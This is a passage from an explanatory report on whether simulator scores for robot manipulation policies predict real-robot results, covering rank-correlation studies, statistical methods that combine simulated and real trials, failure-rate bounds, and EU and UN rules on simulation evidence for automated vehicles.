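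Two smaller comparisons gave results in between. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared how five policies performed in three simulators and on a real arm. The researchers varied the tasks in four ways, by changing the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object, and ranked the policies separately under each. The average rank correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

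In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) compared five policies' scores in SIMPLER with published results from real robots. They report a Kendall's tau of 0.60, which is the share of policy pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, so the two rankings agreed on eight of the ten pairs. With five policies and no ties, this corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or 0.8. A random ranking would agree at least this well about 12 per cent of the time.

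| Comparison | Policies and real results | Spearman's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, picking | 752 picking tasks from RoboArena | 0.98 |
| Ide and colleagues | 5 policies, published results | 0.7 or 0.8 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 policies, 5 trials per task and disturbance | 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 in three simulators |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 policies, 180 trials each | 0.58 |
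| Liu and colleagues | 9 policies, videos of RoboDojo's trials | 0.18 to 0.58 |

With so few policies, chance could explain many of the differences in the lower part of the table. An approximate 95 per cent interval for RoboDojo's 0.58 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, which covers all the results below MolmoSpaces but not the MolmoSpaces result.

### Fixed policies and retrained ones

The two most prominent results concern different questions. Kim and colleagues ran policies trained mainly on real-world data in the simulator without further training, and took the real results from tests on physical arms. Their correlation therefore measures how well a simulator can rank finished policies.

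For each method, Chen and colleagues trained a network on simulated demonstrations for the simulated tasks, and another for each of three real robots on demonstrations that people had recorded with that robot. "X-VLA" therefore refers to different networks in the simulated and real rankings, though the same method produced them. This resembles the DRC, where the same teams competed in simulation and on hardware with software they had partly rewritten.

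A method's rank in RoboDojo can change between simulation and real robots because it learns better from one set of demonstrations than from the other, even if the simulator models the physics perfectly. Luck in training may also affect the ranks, since most methods had three training runs for the simulated tasks but only one for each real robot. RoboDojo's correlation of 0.58 is therefore weak evidence that a simulator would misjudge a fixed policy. It is better evidence on whether the method that did best in simulation will also do best when developers train it on their own robot's data, a question many of them face.

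The simulated and real tasks also differed in the study by Chen and colleagues, who deliberately did not match them and advise caution in interpreting the changes in rank. MolmoSpaces did not match individual scenes either, but it tested the same simple skill in many places, both in simulation and in reality. Averaging over many scenes can remove the effect of any one scene's peculiarities, but not the effect of testing different skills.

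### Which policies are in the comparison

RoboDojo's simulated scores identified the best and worst of the ten policies but were almost no help in ranking the ones in between. The rank correlation between simulated and physical scores is 0.58 for all ten. It drops to 0.19 without DM0 and Spirit v1.5, which barely worked anywhere, and to −0.21 without π0.5 as well.

Even the match between simulated and real results at the top of the ranking is uncertain. Two policies, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA and Spatial Forcing, scored higher than π0.5 in simulation, but Chen and colleagues did not include them in the real tests, so the policy that ranked first in simulation has no real score.

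Most of these policies also failed nearly all the time. The best success rate in simulation was 8.8 per cent, and the ten policies together succeeded in 67 of 1,800 real trials. When every policy's success rate is close to zero, small differences in a few tasks determine the ranking. People controlling the robots remotely succeeded 76 per cent of the time in simulation and every time on the real tasks, so the tasks were feasible.

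These low scores make MMRV look surprisingly good. RoboDojo's MMRV is 0.045, or 4.5 points out of 100, which is better than the average of 0.056 that Li and colleagues reported for SIMPLER. But nine of RoboDojo's ten real scores lie between 0 and 12, so most ranking mistakes could only involve policies whose real scores differ by a few points. Someone who trusted the simulator to choose among these policies would lose little, mainly because most of them have similar real scores.

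### Precise alignment and contact

Liu and colleagues blame part of the disagreement on precise alignment and complicated contact between objects. They compared the furthest point each policy reached in six tasks that had similar goals in simulation and on hardware. Averaged across the tasks, every policy did worse on the real robots. Most policies did much worse at sorting objects, hanging mugs and inserting tubes. For some policies, the drop was milder at stacking bowls and sweeping blocks. Averaged across policies, results for filling a pen holder were slightly better on hardware.

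The explanation is plausible, since a tube that is a few millimetres off will not go into its hole, and contact is hard to simulate. SIMPLER's tolerance of wrong friction and weight doesn't contradict this, because picking up a drink can requires much less precision.

However, the tasks also ran on different robots. All the simulated tasks used an ARX X5. On hardware, the bowls and pen holder tasks used a Piper, the tubes task used an ARX X5, and the sorting and mug tasks used a Piper X. The policies did worst on the Piper X, where all ten together succeeded twice in 600 trials, compared with 48 successes on the Piper and 17 on the ARX X5. Some of the loss in sorting objects and hanging mugs may therefore come from the robot, or from the networks trained for it, rather than from contact.

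In RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues group the simulated tasks by the ability they mainly test, which allows another check. If simulation errs mainly on precision, the ranking from the precision tasks should predict real performance worst.

| Simulated category | Rank correlation with overall real score |
|---|---|
| Coping with new scenes | 0.71 |
| Remembering earlier events | 0.61 |
| Following instructions for unfamiliar goals | 0.56 |
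| Long sequences of steps | 0.54 |
| Precision | 0.53 |

Precision comes last by a small margin, and with ten policies, the difference of 0.18 between the top and bottom categories could easily be due to chance. The type of task probably matters, but these data cannot show how much.

The claim that every policy did worse on hardware also applies only to those six tasks. Over all the tasks that Liu and colleagues analysed, six of the nine policies got further on the real robots than in simulation. In RoboDojo's own scores, seven of the ten policies did better on hardware. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so neither result shows whether the simulator makes tasks harder or easier than they are on real robots.

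### Scoring progress by video

The lowest correlation, 0.18, depends heavily on the automatic judge. Liu and colleagues' tables give rank correlations of 0.58 for success, 0.22 for how close failed runs came to finishing, and 0.18 for the furthest progress at any point in a run. RoboDojo's human scores for partial progress give a correlation of 0.43 for the same nine policies.

The judge's scores differed sharply from the human scorers' for some policies. Spirit v1.5 had no successes in the real trials that Liu and colleagues analysed, but its average progress score from the judge was 30 per cent. That put it fifth of nine, ahead of GalaxeaVLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-0. The human scorers gave it 1.6 points out of 100. The two scores measure different things, since the judge's is the highest point of an estimated progress curve and the human scorers' gives credit for completed steps. Still, a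 video model may overestimate progress when a robot moves its hands near the right objects.

A correlation of 0.18 between two sets of estimated progress scores could reflect errors by the judge as well as the simulator. Success is a cruder measure but less open to dispute. The success figures also differ between sources. Liu and colleagues list 17 per cent for π0.5 on hardware, compared with 12.8 per cent on RoboDojo's leaderboard, and 4.7 per cent for InternVLA-A1, compared with 7.2 per cent.

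### How well would another real test do?

A simulator is unlikely to predict real results better than other real results do. The fair comparison for the DRC's simulated contest is therefore the Trials, which predicted the Finals about as well as the simulated contest did. RoboDojo allows a similar comparison because each of its three robots had its own six tasks. The next table gives the rank correlations between the simulated ranking and the ranking on each robot, and between the rankings on different robots.

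| | Real ARX X5 | Real Piper | Real Piper X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ARX X5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Real ARX X5 | | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Real Piper | | | 0.62 |

The policies' ranking on one real robot would have only modestly helped predict their ranking on another. The simulated ranking predicted the order on the Piper slightly better than the real ARX X5 results did. It did much worse for the Piper X, although partial progress decided nearly all of that ranking because only two of 600 trials succeeded. Simulating the ARX X5 specifically gave no obvious advantage in predicting results on the real one.

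*A Practical Recipe* also found that the ranking of its five policies on the real arm depended on the disturbance. Real rankings under different kinds of disturbance had an average correlation of 0.65 with each other. REALM's simulated rankings had an average correlation of 0.70 with the real rankings under the same disturbance. By that standard REALM did well, even though 0.70 is well below 0.98.

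Both comparisons make the simulators look slightly better than they are. Simulated rankings are usually based on many more trials than real ones, so they contain less random error. In RoboDojo, most methods had 6,300 simulated runs but only 60 real trials on each robot. Random error makes two real rankings agree less than they would if they reflected only the policies' true abilities.

The small number of real trials is a serious problem in *A Practical Recipe*. Each policy had about 45 real attempts under each disturbance, five on each of nine tasks. With so few attempts, two policies with true success rates of 45 and 55 per cent would finish in the wrong order about one time in six.

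In RoboDojo, the variation between repeated trials is too small to explain the largest disagreement. Chen and colleagues repeated the full set of real trials three times for π0.5, InternVLA-A1 and GalaxeaVLA, and the standard deviation of each policy's overall score was at most 1.2 points. InternVLA-A1's lead of more than four points over X-VLA is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one session. Eleven of InternVLA-A1's 13 real successes came from two easy tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles, but it would still rank third without them. The repeated trials do not show how retraining the policies would affect their scores.

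### The same simulator with very different results

SIMPLER's results had an average Pearson correlation of 0.92 with real results in the original study by Li and colleagues, but only 0.40 in *A Practical Recipe*. Li and colleagues had matched their scenes closely to the real workspace, and their policies included some very weak ones. The later study used a different arm, new tasks and five recent policies. Evidently, a correlation measured under one set of conditions need not hold under another, even when both studies use SIMPLER.

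*A Practical Recipe* attributes the differences between its three simulators mainly to realism, including whether policies fail for the same reasons as they do on the real arm. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects lowered success rates the most, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced that order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes lowered success rates the most and unfamiliar objects had comparatively little effect. The SIMPLER tests did not include unfamiliar objects. The simulators that came closer to the real pattern of failures also ranked the policies better.

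This is worth checking because a simulator could get an overall ranking right for the wrong reasons. But three simulators are too few to establish a general rule, especially when they differ in physics engine, graphics and many other ways.

The researchers also tested whether slight mismatches between the simulated and real objects could explain the disagreement. In one REALM task, they replaced a banana in turn with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, and trained the policies briefly on each new object. The success rates changed, but the order of the five policies stayed the same, so matching the object exactly mattered little for the ranking in this task.

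Training the policies on a little simulated data before the test raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 and halved its MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. In a ranking of five, swapping two neighbours changes the correlation by 0.1, so the average gain is smaller than the effect of two such swaps per ranking. The researchers chose REALM because it had agreed best with the real results, then used those same results to measure the improvement, so a new group of policies would provide a fairer test.

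### Instructions, camera views and timing

Test settings can change a policy's simulated score by more than the difference between two policies' scores. One example is the execution horizon, the number of planned movements a robot carries out before the policy receives new camera images. When Ide and colleagues ran X-VLA on a simulated WidowX arm in SIMPLER, its success rate was 0 per cent with a horizon of 5, 30 per cent with 10 and 94 per cent with 30. A tester who used a horizon of 5 for every policy would conclude that X-VLA always fails.

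The wording of instructions also affects simulated results. In MolmoSpaces, π0.5 beat π0 by 14 percentage points at picking up objects under some instructions. When Kim and colleagues used phrases that were more common in the policies' training data, the two scored within one point of each other. Ide and colleagues added two irrelevant words to the instructions for SmolVLA-LP, a version of the small model SmolVLA, and its success rate fell by 76 points on one set of simulated tasks. Six of the other seven models they tested lost less than five points.

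Kim and colleagues found that π0.5 depended heavily on the robot's wrist camera. Covering that camera cut the policy's success rate to 2 per cent, while covering the outside camera left it at 20 per cent. Changing the arm's starting position also lowered the success rate, but changing the lighting had little effect. An error in the simulated wrist view could therefore distort a ranking more than a much more visible error in the room's lighting.

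A test also needs a clear rule for when a run ends. The π policies sometimes completed a task and then undid it before time ran out, for instance by letting go of the object, so they score higher if a test stops at the first success than if it checks only at the end. MolmoSpaces found a high correlation between simulated success and RoboArena's partial-success scores, which shows that rankings can stay similar despite some difference in scoring.

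Rankings of policies generally change less than their scores when the test setup changes. When Ide and colleagues changed the execution horizon from 50 to 10 for five models on four groups of simulated tasks, none of the 40 comparisons between models clearly reversed. But rankings can reverse when one policy reacts to a change very differently from the rest. In one benchmark, π0 led SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points before they removed irrelevant text from the instructions, and trailed it by 12.4 points afterwards.

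A harder simulated test can separate policies that otherwise look equal without better predicting how they perform on hardware. On a standard set of simulated tasks, X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded about 98 per cent of the time. When Ide and colleagues moved the target object by 4 to 12 cm, X-VLA fell to 22 per cent and π0.5 only to 90. They then moved objects in SIMPLER, testing the five policies that had published real results. Kendall's tau between simulated and real results was 0.60 whether or not the objects were moved. MMRV improved only from 0.064 to 0.056, well within the margin of error.

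### Simulators that generate video

Some researchers now test policies inside video-generating models. The *PrimeSim* test found a correlation of 0.91 between results from a video model and those from a conventional simulator, so this figure is not comparable with the ones above, which used real robots. If the video model and the simulator both made grasping too easy, their results could agree closely and still rank policies wrongly for hardware.

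Conventional benchmarks can have a similar gap in their evidence. RobotArena Infinity, which converts real scenes into simulated ones, compared its ranking with real results on only one task. That check is weak evidence for the rest of the benchmark, because agreement can vary widely between kinds of disturbance. In *A Practical Recipe*, VLA-Arena's rank correlation was 1.0 when the wording of instructions changed and zero when the scene's appearance changed.

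### Learning from simulation

Simulation can also help a robot without predicting its score. In tests in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot that had to press a button. Experience in simulation cut the mean time from 740 seconds to 371.

This is evidence of transfer, because the model learned something in simulation that helped on the real robot. It does not show that simulated times would have predicted the real ones. The simulated times could have been far too short or too long, and the model could still have learned a useful way to approach the button. To test prediction, researchers would need to time several models on the task both in simulation and on the robot, then compare the two rankings.

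## What a simulated score can support before deployment

A simulated ranking can be enough to choose between two robots, but not to predict how often the higher-ranked one will succeed or to show that it is safe. Each of these judgments needs different evidence.

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know | Evidence needed besides the simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two systems | Which is better (order) | A check that the simulator ranks similar systems correctly |
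| Promise a success rate | How often the system will succeed in use (level) | Real trials under the conditions of use |
| Declare a system safe enough | How often it will fail dangerously (rare failures) | Long real operation, tests of known hazards, and reporting after release |

### Choosing between two systems

If simulated and physical scores have a perfect rank correlation, developers can use simulated scores to choose between two systems, provided both resemble the ones researchers used to check the simulator. But the simulated scores could still all be far higher than the physical ones.

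Simulation is attractive for choosing between policies because real comparisons need so many trials. If one policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, a laboratory would need about 290 real trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Most studies run about 20 to 40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. A simulator that has correctly ranked policies with similar success rates can therefore be a better guide than a small real test.

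If policies have close simulated scores, a laboratory can compare them in real trials and save time by scoring each run by progress instead of only success or failure. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that stops testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With this method, scoring by progress cut the hardware trials by about 45 per cent, and one difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took 18 trials scored by progress. However, the policy that makes the most progress may not finish the task most often.

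### Promising a success rate

A company that promises a 90 per cent success rate needs to know how often its robot will succeed in physical use, and simulated scores can be far from physical ones, as they were for the winner of BARN's 2026 contest. More simulated runs would not have closed that gap, because they only reduce the random error in the simulated score.

Real trials measure physical performance directly, but small samples are very noisy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) tested how often π0.5 could grasp a letter-shaped object. Three sets of 20 real trials gave success rates of 75, 55 and 75 per cent, while a separate set of 300 gave 65 per cent. That much variation is normal for sets of 20, because if the true rate is 65 per cent, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 21 percentage points for 20 trials, compared with 5 points for 300.

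### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Researchers can correct a simulator's bias with a small number of matched trials. In prediction-powered inference, they take the average score from a much larger set of simulated trials and add the average difference between real and simulated scores in the matched ones:

estimated real score = (1/N) Σ f<sub>j</sub> + (1/n) Σ (y<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>)

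Here f<sub>j</sub> is the score in each of the *N* extra simulated trials, and y<sub>i</sub> and f<sub>i</sub> are the real and simulated scores in each of the *n* matched trials.

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 extra simulated trials. In 50 matched trials, it succeeds 78 per cent of the time in simulation and 66 per cent on the robot. The simulator overstates success by 12 points, so the estimated success rate on the robot is 80 − 12 = 68 per cent. This is two points above the robot's measured rate because the 50 matched situations are slightly harder than average, at least in simulation.

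The estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the simulator is, as long as the matched and extra trials are both random samples of the conditions the promise covers.

An older technique, the method of control variates, also multiplies the simulated scores by a number β, which reduces the influence of a poor simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and cars:

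estimated real score = (1/n) Σ (y<sub>i</sub> − βf<sub>i</sub>) + (1/N) Σ βf<sub>j</sub>

The best β is N/(N + n) × Cov(f, y)/Var(f), and the estimate then has a variance of:

(Var(y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

Var(y)/n is the variance from the real trials alone, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores in matched trials. As N grows, N/(N + n) approaches 1, so simulation can at best reduce the variance to 1 − ρ² times its value from the real trials alone.

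| Correlation between matched trials | Variance remaining, at best | Matched trials that do the work of 100 real-only trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 19 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 51 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 84 |
| 0 | 100% | 100 |

The margin of error shrinks more slowly than the variance because it is proportional to the variance's square root. It falls by 56 per cent at a correlation of 0.9 and by 8 per cent at 0.4.

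Choosing β, the weight on the simulated scores, matters most when the simulator is poor. Basic prediction-powered inference fixes β at 1, so it helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.4, adding simulation would raise the variance of the estimate by at least 20 per cent.

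The correlation in these formulas is between matched trials of one policy, whereas most benchmarks report the correlation between rankings of different policies. If three policies succeed 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time both in simulation and on the robot, the rankings match perfectly. But if the situations where each policy fails in simulation are unrelated to those where it fails on the robot, the matched-trial correlation is zero, and these methods save no real trials. The 0.98 that MolmoSpaces reported for ranking policies therefore can't be used in these formulas.

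Conversely, a simulator might correctly show which situations are hard for each policy but score one policy 30 points too low. The matched-trial correlations would then be high, but the ranking could still be wrong.

### What this has saved in real trials

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation*, combining simulated and physical trials reduced the hardware testing needed by 20 to 25 per cent when simulation predicted physical results reasonably well. The researchers tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a single photograph.

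One policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, was tested on the same task with other objects. The researchers repeatedly sampled 60 of these objects, with five real runs for each, and added simulated runs with up to 700 others. The correlation between paired real and simulated results averaged 0.72. Adding the simulated runs narrowed the 90 per cent confidence interval for the policy's average score from a width of 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated that real testing alone would have needed over a quarter more hardware effort to reach the same precision.

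They also tested π0 from four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20 per cent. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had apparently captured the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but little else. A developer therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on a varied set of tasks will hold for a narrower one.

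These savings are smaller than the best case, about 52 per cent at a correlation of 0.72 and 35 per cent at 0.59, partly because the researchers used conservative intervals that remain valid for small samples. They warn that when real trials are few, the usual control-variate intervals may contain the true value less often than they should. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection, so the estimates also depend on that collection being similar to the real objects.

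The savings can be much larger for driving. Luo and colleagues estimated how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 matched drives and 781 extra simulated ones. They would have needed 807 real drives to get the same precision without simulation. The correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.995, but the simulator had reconstructed the scenes of those same drives, and the distance to other cars probably depends heavily on the scene. The savings are unlikely to be as large for robots that handle objects.

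The same study found almost no benefit for a four-legged robot following speed commands, where the correlation was 0.07. Training a network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. By the paper's calculation, matching this improvement would have taken 38 per cent more real tests, but that leaves out the matched trials used to train the network. However, the published variances differ by only 6 per cent, which is equivalent to running about 6 per cent more tests.

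*Beyond Binary Success* reports a larger improvement. With 1,000 extra simulated trials, its three estimates for π0.5 became 70, 66 and 71 per cent, and their standard deviation fell from 11.5 points to 2.6. For π0, the standard deviation fell from 5.8 points to 2.9. But three estimates are too few to measure a spread reliably. Estimates from 20 real trials should have a standard deviation of about 11 points for either policy, so the 5.8 was already low by chance. A true standard deviation of 2.6 points would require a correlation of about 0.97 between matched real and simulated results.

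Matching simulated trials to real ones can be difficult because someone must measure where every object is. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a network to predict success from a picture of the starting scene. For a block-stacking robot, they trained it on 5,000 simulated runs and 100 real ones, then applied it to 200 photographs of real scenes in which the robot had not run. They used the real results to correct the network's bias. The method reduced the variance of the estimate, although the paper's largest reduction, 38.4 per cent, comes from a driving test in which a detailed simulation stood in for the real world.

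### Declaring a system safe enough

Suppose a robot completes 300 simulated runs without a failure. If its failure rate in the simulator is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is 0.0099, and smaller when *p* is higher. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the simulated failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For any number of runs without failure, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

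This bound covers only failures the simulator can produce. A simulator that doesn't model motor heating will never produce an overheated forearm, like those that stopped Atlas robots at the DRC Finals. If such a fault stops the real robot once in 50 runs, 300 million simulated runs without failure would still put the bound on the simulated rate at one in 100 million.

The 300 runs must also represent the conditions of use. Three hundred runs on dry, level floors provide no bound for wet ramps.

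The same arithmetic applies to real runs, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to model. It takes about 300 runs without a failure, or about 470 with one, to put the real failure rate below 1 per cent. Even 1 per cent may be far too high, because a robot that does 100 tasks a day would then fail about once a day.

Combining real and simulated trials doesn't remove this limit. The dangerous cases are those where the simulation succeeds and the robot fails, and only matched trials can show how common they are. If 60 matched trials include no such case, the true rate could still be almost 5 per cent, however many simulated runs the developer adds. If the robot and the simulation both succeed every time, the measured variance is zero, so the usual formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero.

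Luo and colleagues limit their method to average performance and say that safety validation also needs measures of rare, severe outcomes and tests aimed at known failures. An average can also obscure differences in how severe failures are. A robot that stops and waits for help and one that drops a load on someone's foot both score zero for the task, so a robot that succeeds more often may still be more dangerous.

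For driving, the target death rates are so low that no developer could confirm them before release. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for automated vehicles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that vehicles meet this limit would take about 30 million hours of real driving without a death, or 1,000 vehicles driving day and night for more than three years. Any change to the software during that time could make the earlier hours less relevant.

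### What regulators accept for automated driving

Under the same regulation, manufacturers of fully automated vehicles may use simulation as evidence for type approval, the official authorisation of a vehicle model, but not as the only evidence. The approval authority must also conduct or witness physical tests that apply to the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive.

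Track tests include keeping in lane, changing lanes, following another vehicle, and avoiding pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles. Road tests include junctions, roundabouts, traffic signals and roadworks. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one known test. DARPA hid the exact layouts of its simulated courses from teams for a similar reason.

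A manufacturer that submits simulated results must pass a credibility assessment of its simulation tools. It covers five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. To show these, the manufacturer must:

- keep each version of the simulator it used and trace every result to a version
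- show that the people who check and run the simulations are competent
- document the real data behind the models and how it fitted them
- check for programming and numerical errors, and find the inputs that affect the results most
- compare simulated and real results, such as vehicle speeds, object detection rates and the time left before a collision
- estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary

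The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests to check the complete tool. The outcome determines which uses the simulated results count for. A simulator might qualify for dry motorways but not for snow. This assessment is much more relevant to a safety decision than a rank correlation is, because it concerns whether particular simulated results match real ones under stated conditions.

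The regulation sets no minimum correlation between simulated and real results. Manufacturers set their own threshold and must justify it for the purpose of the test. This flexibility is reasonable, since a simulation of emergency braking needs different accuracy from one of route planning. But it makes the assessment depend heavily on how well the authority can challenge the manufacturer's choice.

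*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since added tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, without changing the rules on simulation. Fully automated vehicles had been limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year, and the European Commission wanted further safety requirements before allowing unlimited numbers of self-parking cars. The new test scenarios include small objects behind curves and on ramps, and moving objects that cross the car's path.

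The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The proposal for one of the rules, a global technical regulation, combined virtual, track and real-world testing with a documented safety case and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

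That regulation takes effect in each participating country only through that country's own rule-making, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but cautioned that they are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

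### Humanoids and other general-purpose robots

These rules apply only to road vehicles. Where the law requires approval for a humanoid in a warehouse or a home, other rules would apply, such as those for machinery or workplaces.

The driving rules would also be hard to adapt to a general-purpose robot. Regulators can list typical road hazards because roads have lanes, signals and a limited range of users, but there is no comparable list for a robot that people can ask to do almost anything. A regulator could instead approve a narrow use, such as carrying boxes of up to 10 kg along marked aisles. The tests could then cover different loads and floors, people stepping into the robot's path, a failed joint and a loss of power. Passing these tests would provide little evidence about how the same robot would perform when lifting a patient.

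### How far to rely on simulation

The case for relying more on simulation is strongest for rare, dangerous situations. Suppose a person steps in front of a robot once in 10,000 runs, and the robot hits them 5 per cent of the time. Ordinary testing would produce one collision in 200,000 runs on average, and nobody should try to produce more with real people. A simulator can create the situation thousands of times in a day, vary the person's speed and distance, and repeat each failure exactly while engineers look for the cause. Kadian and colleagues also point out that simulation is cheaper and can compress decades of experience into days.

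But the simulator must be accurate in exactly the situations that have the least real data to check it against. The risk also depends on how often those situations occur, which can be measured only in real operation. If people step in front of the robot once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 10,000, the risk is ten times higher, even if every simulated collision is realistic.

Testing heavily in one simulator can also reward policies that exploit its faults, as with the agents in Habitat that slid along walls. Kadian and colleagues mention other cases, including simulated creatures that evolved to be tall and moved by falling over instead of walking. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best may select for such tricks without noticing. Checking the simulator against older policies might not reveal the problem, because those policies may not have learned the trick.

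Simulated failures are therefore more useful for safety than simulated successes. A developer can often check a failure with a few careful trials on the robot, then fix either the policy or the simulator. A simulated success can't rule out a fault that the simulator doesn't model. It makes sense to use most simulated runs to search for failures and compare versions, and save scarce robot time for measuring the final version's success rate and finding out what breaks.
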